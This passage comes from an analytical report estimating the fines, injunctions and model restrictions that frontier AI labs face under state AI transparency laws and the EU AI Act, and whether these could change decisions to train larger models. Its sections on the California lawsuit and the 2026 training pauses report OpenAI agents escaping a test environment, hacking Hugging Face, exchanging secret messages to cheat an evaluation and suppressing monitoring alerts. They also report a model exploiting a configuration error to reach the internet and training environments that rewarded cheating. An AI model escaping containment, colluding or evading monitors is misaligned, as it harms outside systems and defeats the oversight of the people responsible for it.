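| California, middle | 30% | 25% | 80% | 75% | about 5% | $1 million |
| California, high | 100% | 50% | 80% | 75% | 30% | $13 million |
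| New York, low | 10% | 25% | 80% | 50% | 1% | $250,000 |
| New York, middle | 35% | 35% | 80% | 75% | 7% | $2 million |
| New York, high | 100% | 60% | 80% | 75% | 36% | $37 million |
| Illinois, low | 20% | 25% | 80% | 50% | 2% | $250,000 |
| Illinois, middle | 45% | 35% | 80% | 75% | 9% | $2 million |
| Illinois, high | 100% | 60% | 80% | 75% | 36% | $40 million |
| EU, low | 20% | 30% | 50% | n/a | 3% | $5 million |
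| EU, middle | 40% | 60% | 60% | n/a | 14% | $33 million |
| EU, high | 100% | 80% | 60% | n/a | 48% | $392 million |

For California, the low case assumes that the breach stays inside the company and that the law has an even chance of surviving federal opposition. The fine is a quarter of the cap for one violation, close to Meta's 27 percent under the GDPR. The middle case assumes a 25 percent chance that the Attorney General uses SB 53, because The Midas Project's allegation has had no visible result and Bonta chose other laws in November. The fine is the cap for one violation, near what Sephora and Healthline paid. The high case assumes a public scandal with the 13 violations from the earlier example. It leaves out daily counting, which no court has adopted.

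New York's middle estimate is a little higher than California's because a dedicated office will administer the law. The middle fine assumes one violation at the full $1 million and a later one at a third of the $3 million cap. The high fine is the $37 million maximum from the 13-document example. The low case is the same as California's because there is no enforcement record to test these estimates.

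Illinois differs mainly in requiring an outside audit, which should catch breaches that would otherwise stay hidden. The chance of discovery is therefore higher in the low and middle cases. These figures apply from 2028. A fine is less likely in 2027, before the framework and audit duties begin. The fine in the high case covers a missed audit as well as the same 13 failures.

In the low case for the EU, a cooperative signatory settles or is fined at the smallest share of the maximum in the table of past fines. The middle case takes into account how quickly the Commission made its first requests, and uses the median share of turnover for the fine. In the high case, which is based on the fine on X, a repeat offender pays the full 3 percent of turnover. With projected 2026 revenue of about $50 billion, Anthropic would face fines of about $20 million, $125 million and $1.5 billion in the three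 cases.

The risks of fines under the four laws are correlated. A scandal large enough to make a California fine likely would also draw the attention of regulators in New York, Illinois and the EU, so large fines would tend to come together. The middle probabilities could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The first penalty under SB 53 would do the most to improve these estimates, because it would show that an attorney general is willing to use the law and how a court counts violations.

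## What can courts and regulators impose besides fines?

Courts and regulators can order a company to change how it builds and tests models, make it give up profits, or keep a model off a market. Any of these could cost more than the fines estimated above. In the American states, these remedies come from consumer protection and nuisance laws that long predate frontier AI. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53's own sanction for a large developer that breaks its disclosure duties is the civil penalty. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission restrict a model.

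| Remedy | Source | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty for missing documents, false statements or a broken framework | Transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois | State attorneys general |
| Bar on operating without a current disclosure statement | Transparency laws of New York and Illinois | The state; the stated sanction is a daily fine |
| Order to stop or change a practice (injunction) | Older law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General; private plaintiffs who lost money or property |
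| Order to remove a public hazard (abatement) | Older law of public nuisance | Mainly public authorities |
| Return of money to victims (restitution) or surrender of profits (disgorgement) | Older law | Attorney General; private plaintiffs mostly for restitution only |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | EU AI Act | European Commission |

### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest case so far began with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Once outside the test environment, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging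 Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. They exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on the evaluation, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. His office described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit that oversees it, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco Superior Court.

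In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, deliberately removed safeguards from them during experiments, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also lists later discoveries, including attacks on code databases, access to foreign government databases with health information, and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that gave agents administrator-level control.

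Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from the losses of control that OpenAI reported to his office, and IBTimes UK points out that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some may have been minor escapes that harmed no one. The state can't tell which, because it alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over details.

The state brings two claims in the suit. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social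 value of unsafe testing.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to make its testing and development safe. According to Engadget, that would mean monitoring systems and secure test environments. He also seeks civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the practices he calls risky.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The state disputes the last claim, describing the company's answers to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

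No court had ruled on either claim by late November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which covers Bonta's newsletter from the following Sunday, mentions no ruling.

### Where SB 53 fits in the case

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. Its introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and press accounts describe no SB 53 claim, so SB 53 appears to play at most a minor part in the case.

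That is a little surprising, because some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The state claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and made misleading statements about its safeguards. But to use SB 53, the state would have to identify a commitment in the published framework that OpenAI broke, or a false statement about risks on the scale the law covers. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can rely on any public statement likely to deceive people, including a blog post about secure test environments.

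SB 53 could still lead to an injunction indirectly. The Attorney General could base an unfair competition claim on an SB 53 breach and ask a judge to order the company to follow its published framework. No court has decided whether such a claim is valid. If it is, a breach with a fine capped at $1 million could lead to an order to stop training until the company has installed the safeguards it promised.

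### What the older remedies could cost

The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations would carry the same penalty as one SB 53 violation at the cap. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, they would owe $3.5 million for the Hugging Face attack.

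The total becomes large only if a court counts misleading statements by the number of times the company made them or the number of people they reached. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge set the rate at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, but counted hundreds of thousands of brochures and other communications. OpenAI has far more customers than a mesh manufacturer, so a similar count is conceivable. But the state would have to show that the statements about testing reached Californians in a business context, which is harder for a technical report than for a sales brochure.

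Disgorgement is harder to estimate. A 2023 state law lets the Attorney General seek it in unfair competition cases, but OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025, so the court would first have to decide what counts as a profit. It could treat the money OpenAI saved by not building proper safeguards as its gain. If adequate monitoring and isolation would have taken an illustrative 100 more staff at $1 million each, the gain would be $100 million for each year of the practice. An order to surrender all profits from the models involved would be larger in principle, but it would be very difficult to separate the contribution of unsafe testing from everything else that made the models sell.

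Abatement has produced some of the largest sums in California nuisance law. A trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead paint from homes in ten counties and cities. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to apply nuisance law so broadly. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product.

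California's theory concerns how OpenAI tests its models, and it may be easier to call testing a nuisance than to call a sale one. The theory also makes a large cleanup fund less likely, since there are no contaminated houses to repair. The main cost would probably come from changing the tests and from any delay while a court or its appointed monitor checked the changes. If a new flagship model raises OpenAI's revenue by 5 percent, as assumed earlier, a three-month delay would hold back about $500 million in sales, more than the company's maximum EU fine on 2025 revenue.

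How much OpenAI would lose also depends on what it would have done anyway. After the attack, it promised more isolated test environments and significantly more spending on intervening when models misbehave, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court order making those promises binding would add little to OpenAI's costs, but it would matter more later, when the company might want to relax them.

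### Florida's motion and a nonprofit's suit

On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction that would forbid OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). He had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 under the state's consumer protection law and common law, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. The suit also seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages and disgorgement (PPC Land, 2026).

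None of the transparency laws contains a requirement like this. To grant the request, a Florida judge would in effect have to create a licensing system for one company, under a statute written for deceptive advertising and unfair sales. That alone makes the request unlikely to succeed in full. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* also raises a geographical problem. The provision Uthmeier cites makes injunctions effective throughout the state, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so an order that stopped development only inside Florida might change very little.

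The judge had not ruled on the motion when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and no ruling appears to have followed. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models by then, which weakens the argument that a court needs to act urgently.

Private groups can seek injunctions too. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, seeking an order that bars OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requires changes to what it calls unsafe development practices. LASST says it knows of no AI hack against its own systems. It is using the Unfair Competition Law to enforce California's anti-hacking statute, and plaintiffs could one day use the same law to bring SB 53 into a similar case.

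A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's claim that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a broadly similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim isn't frivolous, though OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If LASST wins on this point, developers in California will have to worry about private plaintiffs as well as the Attorney General, though only he can collect SB 53 penalties.

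### The Commission's power over a model

The EU's AI Act itself provides the power to restrict a model, normally as the last in a series of steps set out in Articles 91 to 93.

The Commission can first demand documents and information, as it did in August. If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access through a programming interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code.

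The Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act requires only that such a request be necessary and appropriate, and sets no separate test for withdrawal. Before the Commission requests measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

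These powers are limited to the EU market, so a company can train a model of any size in the United States and keep it out of Europe. In 2024, Meta voluntarily withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Under the Act, the measures are also formally requests, and the penalty for refusing one is the fine of up to 3 percent of turnover.

Withdrawing a model from the EU could cost a company some of its European revenue. Alphabet reported 2024 revenue of $102 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, or 29 percent of its total. Meta reported $38 billion from Europe, or 23 percent, based on customers' billing addresses. Most of this revenue comes from advertising, which would continue if the Commission restricted a Gemini or Llama model. Both figures also include countries outside the EU, notably the United Kingdom.

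For OpenAI and Anthropic, the table uses annualized sales from the third quarter of 2026 and assumes that 20 percent come from the EU, a little below Meta's European share. In the first case, the company loses all its EU sales for a month. In the second, the Commission restricts only the newest model, most customers keep using an older one, and EU sales fall by 5 percent.

| Company | Annual sales | Assumed EU sales | Loss in a month: all EU sales | Loss in a month: 5 percent of EU sales |
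|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $8 billion | $670 million | $33 million |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | $13.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $57 million |

If the EU share is 10 percent, each loss would be half as large. The second case is much more realistic, because the Act's powers apply to a particular model and both companies sell several. In that case, a month would cost OpenAI about as much as the middle estimate for an EU fine, and a year about as much as the maximum.

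The table also shows a weakness in the Commission's position. OpenAI's maximum fine on 2025 revenue equals only about 18 days of its assumed EU sales. If a request covered all of a company's models, the company would do better to refuse and keep selling if the first fine were the only penalty. But refusing would also risk further fines, investigations under other laws and the loss of business customers who need a lawful supplier, so outright defiance seems unlikely.

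Regulators can also use older European law to force a chatbot offline. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the EU's privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The episode suggests that a restriction would be short, because a company has a strong incentive to make the changes a regulator wants.

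The chance of a withdrawal under the AI Act must be well below the 14 percent middle estimate for an EU fine after a serious breach. One or two percent is a reasonable guess, because the Commission has not yet publicly gone beyond requests for information and can accept commitments instead.

### Do published promises create the exposure?

A transparency law could cost a company more than the law's own penalties if the documents it requires help plaintiffs win under general law. A framework records specific promises, which a lawyer can compare with what the company did. Nolan's account shows that The Midas Project made its accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex this way, using only OpenAI's published framework and system card, without an injured victim or a leaked memo.

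Developers could also be sued over honest mistakes. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false statements, but liability under the older Unfair Competition Law generally depends on whether a statement is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. A developer that made a mistaken claim in a required report could therefore avoid a penalty under SB 53 and still face a suit under the older law. It could argue that the legislature meant to protect such statements, but it would have to persuade a court.

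The suits so far give the argument little support. Florida isn't one of the three states with a transparency law, yet its motion depends heavily on OpenAI's own words. It quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them, and a warning from board member Paul Christiano about catastrophic loss of control. No statute required either statement. LASST's claim rests on unauthorized access to computers, so it doesn't need a promise. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October sued over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

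In the California case, Bonta also cites voluntary disclosures, including an October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. His office has also argued that the technology may be new, but California's laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices are not (An ninh Thủ đô, *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*). An attack by 700 agents on another company would very probably have led to a suit even without SB 53. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI over the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

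A company that sees its research papers and blog posts quoted in complaints has a reason to make fewer voluntary statements. In the three states, though, it must still publish a framework and transparency reports and keep unredacted copies for five years. Those documents would then make up more of the evidence, and investigators could obtain the full versions with a subpoena. A company can reduce this legal risk by making vaguer promises, though accurately warning about a danger also helps it defend against a claim of deception.

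Even if the required documents raised the chance of a judgment as large as Johnson & Johnson's $302 million by only one percentage point, a company's expected costs would rise by about $3 million. By comparison, the middle estimate for SB 53's own penalties in California, a 5 percent chance of a $1 million fine, is an expected cost of $50,000.

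## Could any plausible expected cost change a decision to scale?

Expected costs probably would not change the decision to scale for a company that already trains frontier models. Fines and compliance costs are small compared with the gain from a better model, and a company can avoid the fines at any scale of training by publishing what the law requires. The main exception is a company that has promised in its published framework to stop training under certain conditions.

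### Becker's model of deterrence

The standard model of deterrence comes from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. In the reprinted version, *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money and U the value the person puts on an outcome, then:

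expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A company that cares only about average profit would break the law when the gain from doing so (Y) is larger than the probability of being fined times the size of the fine (p × f).

Suppose a transparency report would cost $500,000 to prepare. If the chance of a fine for not preparing it is 5 percent and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $50,000, and skipping the report saves $450,000 on average. To make skipping it more expensive than preparing it, a state would have to raise the fine above $10 million or the probability above 50 percent, with the other unchanged.

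Attitudes to risk change this calculation slightly. Becker showed that a larger punishment deters people who dislike risk more than an equal percentage increase in the probability of conviction does, while the reverse is true for people who like risk.

Becker also pointed out that catching offenders costs the public money, whereas a fine only transfers it. A state can therefore save on enforcement by making up for a low chance of conviction with a high fine. California, New York and Illinois have a low chance of imposing a fine, but their present caps keep the fine for one violation too low to make up for it.

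### The smaller of two costs

Becker's rule can predict whether a company will break a disclosure law, but it predicts little about how large a model the company will train. This is because training the model is legal, and the offence is failing to disclose.

Suppose a company is considering a $3 billion training run and expects a net gain of $300 million before any cost of the law. Compliance for one such model costs about $3.1 million, at the doubled prices used earlier. If the company withholds the documents, it has a 5 percent chance of paying the maximum fine. The table shows the average result of each choice.

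| Maximum fine | Train and disclose | Train without disclosing | Don't train | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $296.9 million | $299.95 million | 0 | Train without disclosing |
| $100 million | $296.9 million | $295 million | 0 | Train and disclose |
| $10 billion | $296.9 million | −$200 million | 0 | Train and disclose |

The company switches to disclosure once the fine passes $62 million, which is $3.1 million divided by 5 percent. Raising the fine beyond that, even to $10 billion, has no further effect, because the company already discloses fully and no longer risks being fined. The amount of training stays the same.

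The law therefore raises the cost of scaling by at most the compliance cost or the expected cost of noncompliance, whichever is smaller. In this example, it would change the decision only if the company expected to gain less than $3.1 million, or 0.1 percent of the cost of the run. No laboratory can forecast the return on a new model that precisely. For the smallest run the state laws cover, which costs $140 million, the same amount is 2.2 percent of the cost, still well within the error of any forecast.

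For a developer already above the threshold, even $3.1 million overstates the added compliance cost of choosing a larger model over a smaller one because, as shown earlier, compliance costs barely rise with model size.

The argument assumes that a company can comply cheaply. A company that tries to comply may still make a mistake, such as omitting something the law requires from a system card. That leaves a small risk of a fine, but the risk hardly depends on the size of the model. The highest compliance estimate given earlier, which assumed 500 extra staff, was $516 million a year, or 17 percent of a $3 billion training run. A company facing that bill might well postpone something, although the same staff would cover every model it trained that year.

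### Three fines

The three scenarios below use fines from earlier sections. In the first, a court imposes California's maximum fine for one violation. In the second, the developer from the 13-document example pays $13 million in California and $37 million in New York. In the third, the European Commission fines OpenAI the full 3 percent of its 2025 turnover.

OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $109 million a day. If a new flagship model raises that revenue by 5 percent, delaying the model by a month costs $170 million, the figure given earlier.

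| | One violation in California | 13 documents, California and New York | EU fine at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | $50 million | $392 million |
| Share of a $140 million run | 0.7% | 36% | 280% |
| Share of a $3 billion run | 0.03% | 1.7% | 13% |
| Share of OpenAI's $50 billion for compute in 2026 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI revenue | 13 minutes | 11 hours | 3.6 days |
| Share of the cost of a month's delay | 0.6% | 29% | 230% |
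| Probability after a serious breach | 5% | 30% in California, 36% in New York | 48% |
| Expected cost | $50,000 | $17 million | $188 million |

The last two rows use the middle probability for the single violation and the high probabilities for the other two, so they apply to a scandal in which the breach is already public. The middle estimate for an EU fine was a 14 percent chance of paying $33 million, an expected cost of only $4.6 million.

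The costs in the two state scenarios are minor for a company of OpenAI's size, even if the fine is certain. The $50 million fine is large compared with the cost of the smallest covered run, but a developer with several billion dollars in revenue spends far more than $140 million a year on its models.

The EU fine is harder to dismiss. It would cost OpenAI as much as a delay of more than two months. Anthropic's maximum fine on its projected 2026 revenue is about $1.5 billion, half the price of the $3 billion run. Under the same 5 percent assumption, a month's delay would cost Anthropic about $280 million, so the fine would equal more than five months of delay. The cheap way to avoid it is to meet the Act's requirements and answer the Commission's letters.

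### Break-even fines and probabilities

A fine could delay a release if complying took time. Suppose a company has finished a model but needs another month to complete the assessment its release documents must describe. It can wait, or it can release the model with inadequate documents and risk a fine. Waiting has the lower expected cost only if the fine is larger than the cost of the delay divided by the probability of having to pay the fine.

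The table shows the break-even fine for the earlier low and high estimates of what a month's delay would cost OpenAI ($33 million and $170 million). The last column is for a company that cannot comply at any price and would have to give up the $300 million gain from the earlier example.

| Probability of a fine | To outweigh a $33 million delay | To outweigh a $170 million delay | To outweigh a $300 million gain |
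|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (California, middle) | $660 million | $3.4 billion | $6 billion |
| 14% (EU, middle) | $240 million | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 48% (EU, high) | $69 million | $354 million | $625 million |

At a 5 percent probability, California would need a fine 660 times its cap to make waiting worthwhile in the cheapest case.

With a $1 million fine, a company would lose less by paying than by waiting a month, even if it were certain to be caught. With a $50 million fine, the $33 million delay costs less than the expected fine only if the chance of being caught is above 66 percent, and the $170 million delay always costs more. With OpenAI's EU maximum of $392 million, the thresholds are 8 percent for the $33 million delay and 43 percent for the $170 million delay.

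Of the fines here, only an EU fine near the maximum could plausibly make a company delay a release to finish its paperwork, and only if the company thinks such a fine is likely. The past fines in the earlier table were mostly far below the maximum. Even if the company did wait, it would release a model of the same size a month later.

All of these figures depend on the guess about how much revenue a new model adds. For a routine update that customers would barely notice, a month's delay costs almost nothing, so a modest fine is enough to outweigh it. Delaying a model from a large training run probably costs much more, because a company wouldn't spend billions on a model that it expected to make little difference.

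### Breaking a promise to halt

If a company's own framework commits it to stop training, the company no longer has a cheap way to comply. It has to stop, and the cost of compliance is the cost of the delay.

Suppose a framework requires the company to halt training when a model passes a certain test and to resume only after improving its security, which takes three months. On the 5 percent assumption, the halt would cost OpenAI about $500 million in delayed sales. Continuing to train would violate SB 53, which carries a fine of at most $1 million per violation. Even if a fine were certain, a court would have to count about 500 violations before halting became cheaper, or about 10,000 if the chance of a fine were 5 percent. The widest count discussed earlier has a maximum fine of $91 million, which at that 5 percent chance gives an expected cost of about $4.6 million.

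SB 53 allows fines for breaking the promise, but the current cap is too low to enforce a promise that is expensive to keep.

The company can also lawfully amend the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let it change the rule and resume training before publishing. However, California's law requires the framework to describe how the company revises it, including any criteria that trigger an update, so a company that ignores its own revision procedure commits another violation. The justification also can't be materially misleading. A company can reduce both risks by writing a flexible procedure and giving its real reason, which may be that competitors are not stopping.

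In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). SB 53 had then been in force for less than two months. The timing doesn't show that the law caused the change, and Anthropic's public argument was about what happens when one developer pauses and others don't. Still, withdrawing the commitment removed a source of legal risk as well as a constraint on training.

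OpenAI may be moving in the other direction. Its September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The company is drafting a framework to codify the practice. If OpenAI puts a firm rule into the framework that SB 53 covers, continuing a run without the documents would violate California law, and possibly be grounds for the kind of court order discussed earlier.

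### What SB 1047 would have charged

California's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one. The bill based that cost on average cloud prices at the time of training.

The table applies those rates to the two training budgets used throughout and to the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final run.

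| Training run | Cost of computing | First violation, 10% | Later violation, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest run covered by the state laws | $140 million | $14 million | $42 million |
| GPT-4.5 | $400 million | $40 million | $120 million |
| High estimate for a 2026 run | $3 billion | $300 million | $900 million |

The high figure is based on OpenAI's spending rather than cloud list prices, so it's rougher than the other two. A company that owns its chips might face a penalty calculated on the cloud price, which could be about twice what the company actually spent.

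For the $3 billion run, a first violation would have cost up to 300 times SB 53's cap. This is the only American penalty discussed here in the same range as the EU maximum. It would also have grown with the size of the run, while SB 53's cap would stay the same if a company made its next model ten times larger. A 5 percent chance of paying the full 10 percent of training compute cost would have worked like a 0.5 percent surcharge on that compute, and a 30 percent chance like a 3 percent surcharge.

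The conditions were much narrower, though. The percentage penalties applied only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, so a late document would not normally have led to one. The bill also covered only models above 10^26 operations whose computing cost more than $100 million. The smallest run in the table needs about 70 million chip-hours, so it would have fallen outside the bill if an H100 cost less than about $1.43 an hour.

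The attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's reporting rule, but the stolen credentials and damage to another company's systems could arguably have met SB 1047's harm condition. The Attorney General would still have had to prove that OpenAI broke a duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care, and that the model was large enough to be covered.

SB 1047 would also have regulated training directly. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and build the ability to shut everything down, including the training run. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction or damages. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the pre-training duties, the shutdown requirement and the penalties linked to compute cost among the controversial provisions that lawmakers left out when the bill returned in 2025.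 A company that met the duties could still have trained a model of any size, but the engineering work required before the run could have delayed it more than a report due on release day.

### Do companies really calculate like this?

The expected state fines under SB 53 are smaller than almost any estimate of the compliance cost, so the figures above suggest that a company that compared only these two amounts would ignore much of the law. Most companies don't decide whether to obey a law this way, and the leading laboratories published safety frameworks before any law required them to.

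Becker's model includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, and he expected greater respect for the law, from education for example, to reduce offences at any given level of punishment. Companies also have commercial reasons to comply. In *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law firm Steptoe warns of lost goodwill among people who use AI, in addition to the civil penalties. Business customers may ask for proof of compliance before they sign a contract, and employees who care about safety may leave a company that flouts the rules.

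These motives make a company more likely to publish the documents. They don't give it a reason to train a smaller model, because a smaller model would need the same documents. If every company obeys every rule, the law's only cost is the cost of compliance.

The objection matters more for a promise to halt. A company that obeys the law on principle would stop training even though the fine for continuing is trivial, so SB 53 could have more influence than one would expect from the sums involved. How much more depends on whether the company feels bound by the spirit of its framework or only by the current text, which it may lawfully change.

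Managers may also give legal risk more weight than its expected cost justifies. *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, calls SB 53's $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage proactive compliance. The amount is high compared with many state consumer penalties, and it might alarm a lawyer who advises companies of ordinary size. Lawsuits also take up executives' time and can make embarrassing documents public.

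A manager would have to overweight the expected cost of an isolated California breach by a factor of 3,400 to accept a $170 million delay to avoid it. The factor is about 10 for the 13-document failure and about 37 for the middle estimate of an EU fine. A board that has just watched a competitor's scandal could plausibly overweight the cost by a factor of 10. SB 53's penalty section fines the developer, not executives personally, which removes one common reason for excessive caution.

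Even a manager who is very worried about legal risk has cheaper ways to reduce it than training a smaller model. They can hire more lawyers, take longer over each report or remove ambitious promises from the framework, though removing promises would make the public less safe.

### What interrupted training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026, at a cost far above any state fine. They attributed the interruptions to security concerns and unintended model behavior.

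Anthropic's first large interruption came in April, when it froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These environments are the simulated tasks on which Anthropic trains its models, and new ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and some training runs had accidentally used a model's private reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and restored them only after fixing them.

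In a separate security effort that also began in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this and were each paid at a rate of $1 million a year, including overhead, the effort cost about $38 million. That is more than the $34 million estimated earlier for a year of compliance with the transparency laws.

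OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models it intended to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned RL run, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The main reasons OpenAI gives are the attack and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The company wanted to strengthen its isolation and monitoring before scaling further, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

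OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A few smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

The new monitoring also has a continuing cost, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 percent of the computing used for the activity it monitors. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing that activity uses. If the activity used $1 billion of computing a year, out of the $50 billion committed for 2026, the monitoring would cost $200 million a year, about six times the $34 million compliance estimate.

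OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

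Anthropic's latest delay is the clearest case of a company postponing a larger model. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei explained that the company wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

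Smaller research runs continue during the delay and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress on security by January.

If each pause delayed a flagship release by the same length of time, the 5 percent assumption gives these costs in postponed sales:

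| Interruption | Length | Postponed sales | Multiple of California's $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL training, summer | 2 weeks | about $80 million | 80 |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September | 11 days | about $60 million | 60 |
| Anthropic, pretraining, November to January | at least 6 weeks | about $390 million | 390 |

These rough figures are probably too high because staff and chips can do other work during a pause and some sales would be delayed rather than lost. Even a tenth of each figure would exceed the state cap on fines for a single violation.

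### How far to trust the stated reasons

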